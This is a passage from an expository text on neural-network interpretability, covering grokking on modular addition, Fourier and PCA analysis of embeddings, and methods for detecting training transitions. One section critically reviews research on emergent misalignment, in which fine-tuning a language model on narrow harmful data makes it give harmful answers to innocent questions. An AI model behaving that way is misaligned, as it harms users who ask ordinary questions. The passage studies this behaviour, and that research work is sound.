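The equalities cannot all hold for modular addition unless all the embeddings are identical. They require the same step d from each number's embedding to the next, and P steps lead back to the start, so P·d = 0 and d must be zero. When the embeddings lie on a circle, the sums for pairs with the same answer fall at different points on one line through the centre, so the decoder has to learn to treat them alike. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may need a notion of distance that depends on the decoder.

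### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network does with the embeddings. It uses a few frequencies w_k = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number, and performs these steps:

1. The embedding represents a as cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the angle-addition identities, such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, where α is w_k a and β is w_k b.
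3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, that is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

Every cosine in the last step equals 1 when c is correct. The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so with equal weights the correct answer scores 5. One frequency alone would separate the candidates poorly. For k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is only 1 less than 113. With all five frequencies, that answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5.

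Several measurements besides the periodic patterns support this algorithm. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The team also projected the feedforward activations onto the ten directions that the output layer uses, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

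In a further control for networks with P = 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares keeping or removing the strongest input frequencies with keeping or removing the same number chosen at random. The results confirm that the networks rely on a small set of frequencies.

Why training finds these frequencies is a separate question. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent need not find a Fourier solution just because one exists, and says that earlier work had not fully explained why it does.

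### Gradual progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the visible jump. Restricted loss is computed from only the constant term and the logit terms for the five final frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies. It should be high if the network relies on the trigonometric algorithm, but removing five frequencies should do little damage if the network has only memorised the pairs.

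| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The generalising circuit therefore formed over thousands of passes while the training and test losses barely moved. Test loss dropped when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers to new pairs.

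This may also explain why the circle appeared abruptly in the PCA plots by Liu and colleagues. PCA shows a pattern clearly only when the pattern has more variance than other directions in the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues found that their embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup. A weak circle could have existed long before then, hidden among other directions with similar variance.

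The two measures can be computed only after training, because they use the five frequencies found in the finished network, and another run may learn different ones. They also don't predict when the jump will happen, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

### Five equal frequencies

PCA can fail to show the circles even when the embeddings contain nothing else. Suppose an embedding uses five frequencies with equal strength:

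E_a = (cos w₁a, sin w₁a, …, cos w₅a, sin w₅a)

Over all P numbers, these ten columns have equal variance and zero covariance with one another. The covariance matrix is therefore a multiple of the identity, and its ten eigenvalues are equal. Each component explains 10% of the variance, so the first two explain only 20%. Someone judging the embeddings by that figure might conclude that they had little structure.

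As in the earlier two-unit example, tied eigenvalues leave the choice of axes open. PCA might return these two:

PC1 = (cos w₁a + cos w₂a)/√2, PC2 = (sin w₁a + sin w₂a)/√2

The squared distance of number a from the centre of the plot is then 1 + cos((w₁ − w₂)a), which varies between 0 and 2. The numbers therefore lie at different distances from the centre, even though the embedding consists of five perfect circles.

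Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near-ties cause the same problem. If two directions have variances of 1.02 and 1.00 and noise adds a covariance of 0.02 between them, the principal components rotate by 32 degrees. With variances of 2 and 1, the same noise rotates them by about 1 degree. PCA therefore separates the circles well only when their strengths differ clearly.

A discrete Fourier transform avoids the problem because it fixes the patterns in advance. For P = 113, its basis consists of a constant plus a cosine and a sine for each of 56 frequencies. One multiplies the embeddings by each wave, adds up over the numbers, and measures the length of the result:

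strength of frequency k = ‖Σ_a E_a cos(w_k a)‖² + ‖Σ_a E_a sin(w_k a)‖²

In the example, five frequencies have equal strength and the other 51 have none. Rotating the embedding's axes does not change this result. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the same kind of basis to follow a network's parameters throughout training. The method works because the researcher already knows that the task is cyclic, which is rarely true of a natural task.

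PCA still gives the correct number of directions in the example, since the participation ratio and RankMe are both exactly 10. For comparison, 113 random embeddings with 128 values each would have a participation ratio of about 60. But PCA cannot show that the ten directions form five pairs, or which frequency each pair carries.

This ambiguity may explain an apparent counterexample. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained networks without embeddings and ran PCA on the last layer's weights. A two-layer network grokked without showing a circle. With an extra layer, the network grokked with every activation function tested, but circles appeared for only some of them. They suggest that the two-layer network was not nonlinear enough to form circles.

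Another possible explanation is that the network used too many frequencies for PCA to separate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, and reports experiments in which an extra layer greatly reduced the number. For P = 53 there are 26 frequencies, which give 52 components. If all the frequencies were equally strong, each component would explain about 2% of the variance and PCA would mix them freely. A Fourier transform of the same weights would test this explanation.

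### Two ways to use a circle

Even a clean circle doesn't show how the network adds. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied two one-layer transformers with P = 59, one with standard input-dependent attention weights and one with constant attention weights. Both usually arranged the numbers in a circle along the first two principal components of the embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

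The first network used the "clock", their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. It multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The second used the "pizza", which averages the two embeddings and works with the midpoint:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For example, on a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 7 + 9 all have the answer 4. Their midpoints are at 60, 60 and 240 degrees, which all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. To treat both ends of a line alike, the network can use absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle, so 60 and 240 degrees both become 120.

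The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers differ. The logits show this weakness as an extra factor:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Operation needed | multiplication | absolute value |
| Logit for c, one frequency | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Gradient symmetricity, example network | 33% | 99% |
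| Distance irrelevance, example network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues devised the tests in the last two rows. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's embedding affects a logit in the same way as the same change to b's. The effects match if the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, which constant attention largely guarantees by design. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference determines much of the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

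In a third test, Zhong and colleagues used PCA to isolate one circle at a time, keeping only two principal components of the embeddings, and ran the network on the result. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, while the clock formula explained 75%. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three (a footnote gives 99.7%). Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

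Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights depended on the input. Networks switched from pizza to clock as this dependence increased, and wider networks switched at a higher level of dependence.

Of the networks that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers counted as circular. Some of the others had embeddings that looked like a line or a twisted curve. But the criterion probably misses some circular networks. To count as circular, a network must have first four principal components that each match a single frequency, with an average match of at least 99.5%. If PCA mixes two equally strong frequencies, each component matches either one by only 50%, so the five perfect circles in the example could fail.

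### Whether clock and pizza really differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both networks use the same algorithm. They looked at the weighted sums entering the first feedforward layer, before the activation function. For most units, this sum is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that differ between units. If φ = ψ for every unit, the sums depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two, and the inputs fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the sums depend on four quantities and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring.

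The team tested this prediction by using a Fourier transform to group units by frequency, then applying PCA to each group. In both a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two components explained over 99% of the variance within a group, and the inputs formed a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. The team also recorded which input activated each unit most strongly across hundreds of trained networks. The patterns for constant and ordinary attention were nearly indistinguishable.

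The plots were essential to this result. A true clock would place the inputs on a circle at this stage. A circle and a disc have the same explained variance, split equally between two components, so only the points inside the rim distinguish them.

This is good evidence that the clock does not describe the first feedforward layer. It is weaker evidence that the networks are the same throughout, since the two example networks still had very different gradient symmetricity. That difference may arise because ordinary attention weights change with the input, so the gradients can be asymmetric even when the result is close to a plain sum.

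McCracken and colleagues had already grouped clocks, pizzas and simpler feedforward networks under one abstract scheme that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no factors to use this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates. With k = 14 and P = 113, these include numbers 8 apart, which that frequency barely distinguishes. The network finds the answer where the sets for several frequencies overlap.

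Under this scheme, the number of frequencies should need to grow only logarithmically with P. According to a theoretical bound, four random frequencies are enough for P = 113 to give the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score, with a probability of at least one half. For a modulus ten times larger, the bound gives six. The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely fitted a logarithmic curve across many moduli. Two networks can share this scheme and still differ in how they combine the numbers on each circle.

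### Following embeddings without choosing axes

Similarities between embeddings avoid the mixing problem. If an embedding contains circles with radii r_k, the dot product of the embeddings for i and j is

E_i · E_j = Σ_k r_k² cos(w_k(i − j))

The similarity between the representations of i and j depends only on the difference between i and j, so a table of these similarities has constant diagonal bands. The bands appear even when all the circles are equally strong and PCA shows none of the circles.

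*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) followed such a table for a small network with P = 53. Faint bands appeared by epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum. Test accuracy started to rise at around epoch 450, and the pattern was clear by epoch 1,200. Salah and Yevick judged the bands by eye from a few checkpoints, so the 150-epoch lead over the rise in test accuracy is approximate. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the network did not grok. This shows that learning the embeddings mattered in this network, but not that the bands themselves did, because freezing blocks every change to the embeddings.

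Another approach is persistent homology, which finds loops in a cloud of points. It links every pair of points closer than some distance, fills in any triangle whose corners are all linked, and gradually increases the distance. A loop appears at one distance and disappears at a larger one, and the difference is its persistence. For 12 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at 0.52, when neighbours link, and disappears at 1.73, when triangles fill it in, so its persistence is 1.21. Loops in randomly scattered points usually disappear soon after they appear.

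In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied this to transformers and feedforward networks with three primes. For transformers with P = 197, the persistence of the longest-lived loop in the embeddings stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to 0.20–0.25 when the network generalised. To check that long training alone didn't cause the rise, the team shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformers still grokked and the loop still formed. With 20% or more, they did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the relationship between loops and test accuracy largely disappeared. No dominant loop emerged on a digit classification task, which has no cyclic structure.

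Persistent homology can detect a loop without first projecting the embeddings onto a plane, so it doesn't depend on which components PCA puts first. But it doesn't account for which number each point represents, so scrambling the numbers around a circle would leave the result unchanged even though the circle would then be useless for addition. A Fourier transform or a similarity table would reveal the scrambling. Tang and colleagues describe their measure as a descriptive summary that does not explain the mechanism.

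They also estimated local dimension, the intrinsic dimension around individual points, from the hidden activity. It rose to about 20–25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at grokking. *Less is More* (2025) reports that a drop in average local dimension coincided with the rise in validation accuracy in each run, even though the timing varied between runs. That study measured the drop on training inputs, so the signal doesn't require held-out examples. Local dimension can detect compression onto a curved surface, which PCA may miss, but it doesn't show whether the surface contains a circle.

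The signals differ in timing. In the transformers that Tang and colleagues trained, changes in test accuracy came about 1,000 steps before the corresponding topological changes, or two checkpoints at their spacing. In the feedforward networks the two were nearly simultaneous. The similarity bands, by contrast, came before the rise in test accuracy. The networks and settings differed, but sensitivity could also explain the gap. A weak periodic pattern is visible along the whole diagonal of a similarity table, whereas noise can break up a loop until the circle is strong. (Detecting such transitions automatically raises further problems.)

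The choice of layer also affects when the change appears to happen. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer's weights typically become visibly organised before the full geometry of the embeddings stabilises. A study that follows only the embeddings may therefore date the change too late.

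## Testing whether a geometric change marks a change in behaviour

Different summaries can place the same transition at different training steps, as they did for grokking. One reason is that internal and behavioural changes can happen at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attention heads that each develop gradually while the model's overall performance jumps, because the heads' contributions add up. A researcher who sees a bend, spike or drop in a summary therefore needs to show both that it is abrupt and, separately, that the network's behaviour changed with it.

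### Change points

A change-point method looks for the point that best divides a series in two. The simplest version tries every split, replaces the values on each side with their average, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. Suppose RankMe at eight checkpoints is 10, 11, 9, 10, 15, 14, 16 and 15. Using one average for all eight values gives a total squared error of 54, and splitting after the fourth value reduces it to 4.

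The method also finds a split when there is no jump. For the steady climb 1, 2, 3, …, 8, the best split falls in the middle and reduces the error from 42 to 10. Comparing each split's error with that of a straight-line fit guards against this. The line fits the steady climb perfectly, but on the RankMe series it leaves an error of 15.9, much more than the split does. Extra splits always reduce the error, so the method also needs a penalty for each split.

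A cruder approach flags any large change between neighbouring checkpoints. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts "phase transitions" in image classifiers from epoch-to-epoch changes in how well the network separates the classes, and compares the count with final accuracy. Such counts depend on how often the researcher saves the network. A steady rise of 1 per epoch becomes 5 per checkpoint if checkpoints are five epochs apart.

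### Hidden Markov models over training statistics

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can combine many statistics and many runs. It assumes that training is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint. In state k, the statistics scatter around an average μ_k, and the probability of moving from one state to another between checkpoints is p(s_t | s_{t−1}).

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and the variance of their singular values. They rescaled each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within a run, then fitted one hidden Markov model to runs from 40 random seeds. They chose the number of states using held-out runs and a criterion that penalises complexity.

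The transition probabilities make brief label changes less likely. Suppose states A and B have averages of −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1, and training stays in its current state with probability 0.95. A single reading of 0.5 in a long stretch of A is 2.7 times as likely under B as under A. But switching to B and back is 361 times less likely than staying in A, so the checkpoint keeps the label A. Ordinary clustering, which ignores time, would label it B.

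On modular addition, the runs took several routes through the states. The fastest to generalise went straight from state 1 to state 3, with a drop of 1.68 standard deviations in the size of the weights. Slower runs first entered states with a smaller drop (0.59) or a larger one (2.08). The share of time a run spent in each state predicted when it generalised (R² = 0.977). However, the shares come from the completed run, and a slow run will tend to spend more of its time in the states that precede generalisation, so this result is not a forecast.

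The HMM's states are weak evidence of phase changes. Hu and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten digits, where learning was smooth, and the HMM still divided training into several states. All 40 runs passed through them in the same order. Because an HMM has only discrete states, it has to represent gradual change as a series of steps. Conversely, in modular addition the network memorised the training examples entirely within state 1, so a large change in behaviour occurred without a change of state.

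Forks in the route are more informative. Removing two stabilising features from the CIFAR-100 network split its runs between two routes, one converging after about 3,530 steps on average and the other after about 7,260. On modular addition, adding a normalisation layer and using smaller batches removed the fork and made the network converge about 30 times faster. The forks therefore reflected the training setup more than the task.

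### Local rotation

Some researchers look for a turn in the path of the weights without using PCA. If v_t is the list of weights at step t, they compute

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

This measure is −1 when the path is straight, 0 at a right angle and 1 when the path doubles back. Unlike a turning point in a PCA plot, it does not depend on which stretch of training the researcher analyses.

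However, the cosine can rise without any change in the direction of learning. Suppose each five-step movement combines a steady drift of length d with independent random movement of length r. In a space of many dimensions the cosine is then about

−d² / (d² + r²)

With d = 3 and r = 1, the cosine is −0.9. If the drift slows to d = 1 but keeps its direction, the cosine rises to −0.5. A spike may therefore mean only that learning has slowed relative to the noise.

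### A transition known in advance

One way to evaluate a detection method is to try it on a case where the answer is known. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (2025) does this with a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The network trained on 80% of the number pairs for 500 epochs. PCA on its losses for a fixed set of validation examples gave a curve that changed direction exactly when the validation loss fell sharply. A hidden Markov model fitted to weight statistics found three phases, which roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

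The PCA result was almost guaranteed. The validation loss is the average of the columns in the table that PCA analyses, so when most columns fall together, the curve has to move. The HMM is a better test because the losses were not among its inputs. But the CIFAR-100 result shows that an HMM finds several states even in smooth training, so the evidence is the location of the boundaries between its states, which matched only roughly.

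The ICLR Blogposts article sensibly chooses an easy case, because a method that misses such a clear transition would probably miss subtler ones. Success on this case therefore rules out a useless method, but it doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. Suppose one stretch of training in twenty contains a transition, and a method flags 90% of the stretches with a transition and 30% of those without. Only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

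### An early-warning signal for grokking

A harder test is to detect a transition before it happens. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training updates matters. From the current weights, one takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B. One then returns to the starting point and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the two results are θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

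D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches and η is the step size. Without curvature the gradients would be the same everywhere and D would be 0, so Xu interprets a rise as growing curvature. The onset is the first measurement at which D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline. Xu took this rule from earlier work on modular arithmetic instead of tuning it on the new tasks.

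The two new tasks are SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, which requires tracking how deeply parentheses are nested. The networks had about 1.5 million weights for SCAN and 150,000 for Dyck. Onset came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. No onset was detected in the remaining SCAN run. The lead time, the number of steps between onset and grokking, ranged from 200 to 112,000.

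That range is a problem for anyone who wants to know when grokking will happen. These are all the runs at three of the learning rates, each with three seeds:

| Task and learning rate | Onset (step) | Grokking (step) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
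| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |

In the last group, the run with the earliest onset was the last to grok.

Xu reports that lead time follows a power law, Δt = C · t_grok^α, with α of 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. But Δt is t_grok minus the onset step, so t_grok appears on both sides. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would give a similar exponent. Its lead would be 1,000 steps when grokking comes at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps when it comes at step 100,000, which corresponds to an α of 1.17. The formula also can't forecast grokking by itself, because it requires the grokking step as an input.

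Lead times also depend on the definition of grokking. The main analysis requires 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row, while a later one requires only that accuracy first reach 95%. For one Dyck run, using the later definition moves grokking from step 2,900 to step 600 and cuts the lead from 2,700 steps to 400. In the same run, the first principal component's share of the variance in the weight path peaked at step 600, which is before grokking under the main definition but simultaneous with it under the later one. On SCAN, that share kept rising through grokking, and Xu concludes that its peak is not a universal precursor.

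The defect may partly detect memorisation. Dividing by the gradients makes D grow as they shrink, even if the curvature stays the same. For a single weight w, with loss ½(w − 1)² on batch A and ½(w + 1)² on batch B, both losses have the same curvature everywhere, and D is 2/(|w − 1| · |w + 1|). D rises 33-fold, from 0.02 at w = 10 to 0.67 at w = 2. Gradients also shrink when a network fits its training examples, which by definition happens before grokking.

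The crucial comparison is therefore with runs that never grok. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means none of them grokked, not that their defect stayed below the threshold. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that did not grok.

Xu also intervened on training to test whether the defect plays a causal role:

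| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push that raises the defect | no effect | did not grok | about 50% faster |
| Repeated noise | no effect | somewhat faster | about 40% faster |
| Removing the part of each gradient outside the learned subspace | did not grok | much slower | about 50% slower |
| Penalising that part | did not grok | did not grok | slower |

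Suppression slowed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, much as it did in Xu's two-task run. This is only weak evidence that the defect itself matters, because deleting part of the gradient also removes much else the network could learn from. Removing an equally large part at random would be a useful control. The accelerations are less consistent, and the one on SCAN is small compared with the variation between seeds. The network grokked at about step 8,500 with noise, while three untreated runs grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500.

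Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another warning signal, a ratio computed from hidden states without labels, and reports that it detects the start of representation collapse many epochs before other measures change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, as with the progress measures for modular addition. Researchers can compute both the defect and the hidden-state ratio during training, so they could test each by publishing a forecast before the outcome is known.

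### A rotation that did not track misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weights rotated sharply at the transition to misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same rotation while alternating a model between harmful and safe training.

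They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One training sequence used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and the other began and ended with the safe answers, with the risky ones in between. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight innocent questions, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

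The local cosine spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change with it. The spike did not recur in the later phases, where the cosine oscillated with growing amplitude whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is useful evidence against treating the spike as a general marker, but Rao and colleagues compare a spike from a run with the smallest possible adapter to misalignment rates from a run with a much larger one. The two runs could have changed at different times. They also report no repeated seeds, so it is unclear whether the spike would appear again even with the same adapter.

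The behavioural result changed more when the team controlled for answer length. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky training then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they returned to risky data. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

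The cosine is computed from the adapter's weights, not the model's activations. An adapter adds the product of two matrices, BA, to a layer's weights. In the larger adapter, A and B can rotate without changing BA, so the cosine could show a turn even when the model's computation stays the same. Applying PCA or CKA to activations from the same checkpoints would be a separate test.

Behaviour may also change little by little, with no sudden shift to find. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose gradually as the loss on the harmful training data fell.

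### Jumps created by the score

A gradual change in behaviour can look sudden if the score has a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, and the arithmetic is the same for later checkpoints. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. For ten tokens:

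| Each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the whole-answer score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. With 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% scores exactly zero about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps disappeared in the examples they re-scored with smoother measures.

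A cut-off such as the alignment score of 30 in the misalignment experiment has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is an underlying score and τ the threshold. Suppose alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. As the average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Reporting the average score as well would show the steady decline, although a language model's ratings may not be evenly spaced either.

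Some jumps in performance remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests using the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

Smoother scores can also be worse measures of the skill. If the correct sum is 5,000, the answer 9,000 has one wrong digit and 4,999 has four, so counting wrong digits favours the answer that is much further off.

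Numerical measures of abruptness can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues used one that divides the total range of the scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the sequence 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% gets only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite its obvious jump. A steady climb from 0% to 100% in 20 equal steps would get a higher value, 20.

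Averaging over seeds can hide real jumps, just as averaging the loss over tokens does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar effect across model sizes when they trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could do the task and one that could not, even when they used a continuous loss. The proportion of successful runs grew gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. Researchers therefore need to plot individual runs as well as the average.

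### Checks that make a claim credible

Training the same model with several random seeds shows whether a pattern is an accident of one run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most runs went through similar phases, with boundaries near steps 1,000 and 10,000, and only two were outliers.

But agreement between seeds does not rule out an artefact that all the runs share. The team measured the angle between probes trained on successive checkpoints, which increased until about step 1,000 and then levelled off. The gap between checkpoints also grew until step 1,000 and was constant afterwards, which could produce part of this pattern in every run. Accuracy began to improve at about the same step, and that evidence does not depend on the gap.

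Comparing runs with different seeds allows a stricter test, because a geometric change that marks a change in behaviour should come earlier or later when the behavioural change does. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saved them every 5 steps. The last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was step 24 for one seed of Qwen3-235B and step 12 for another. If a geometric signal occurred at the same step in both runs, it would more likely reflect the training schedule than misalignment. This test requires a continuous measure of behaviour from the same runs and checkpoints as the geometry.

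Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a match. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and a spike counts if it falls within five checkpoints of the behavioural change. One randomly placed spike has about an 11% chance of matching. With five such spikes, the chance that at least one matches is 44%. Researchers also need to define the behavioural change in advance, as the two grokking criteria show.

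Matched training runs usefully complement simulated random walks, as the length-matched answers showed. Testing an early-warning signal for grokking requires comparison runs with the same weight decay that memorise the training data but never generalise, for example because they have too few training examples.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier's weights changed direction at around iteration 2,500. They then trained a second copy with the same starting weights and batches, but nudged its weights very slightly at one point during training. Nudges before the turn led the two networks to disagree later on many test images, while nudges after it had much less effect. Training became less sensitive to small disturbances around the time of the turn, but this doesn't show that the turn caused the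 change.

In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues intervened on the mechanism by changing the architecture so that a single layer could form all of it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and in deeper models the transition came earlier.

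## What explained variance leaves out about the algorithm

Anyone who uses the leading principal components to explain how a network solves a task assumes that the directions with the most variance matter most to the computation. In the direction-removal test by Li and colleagues, language models answered science questions almost as well without their fifty leading components, which is evidence against this assumption. But nobody has a full list of the features a language model computes, so a cleaner test needs a network whose features the experimenter has chosen.

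### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, A. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

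easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and by the end of training the network's outputs matched both perfectly on examples it had not been trained on.

The team then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. They used regression to predict every unit's activation from the feature's value, and calculated how much of the layer's total variance the predictions explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article about these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

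The network can be equally accurate on the easy and hard features because its output weights can compensate for the difference in variance. Suppose the easy feature puts the activity at +3 or −3 along one direction, and the hard feature puts it at +1 or −1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1. Output weights of 1 and 3 turn both into scores of +3 or −3, which gives both answers the same confidence. For a tenfold gap in variance, like the one in the experiment, the second weight only has to be about 3.2 times the first.

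In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. With only those two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later components. A t-SNE plot showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but also showed it poorly once there were several.

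### Why the easy feature dominates

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, so it might explain more variance simply because it was learned first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature still explained more.

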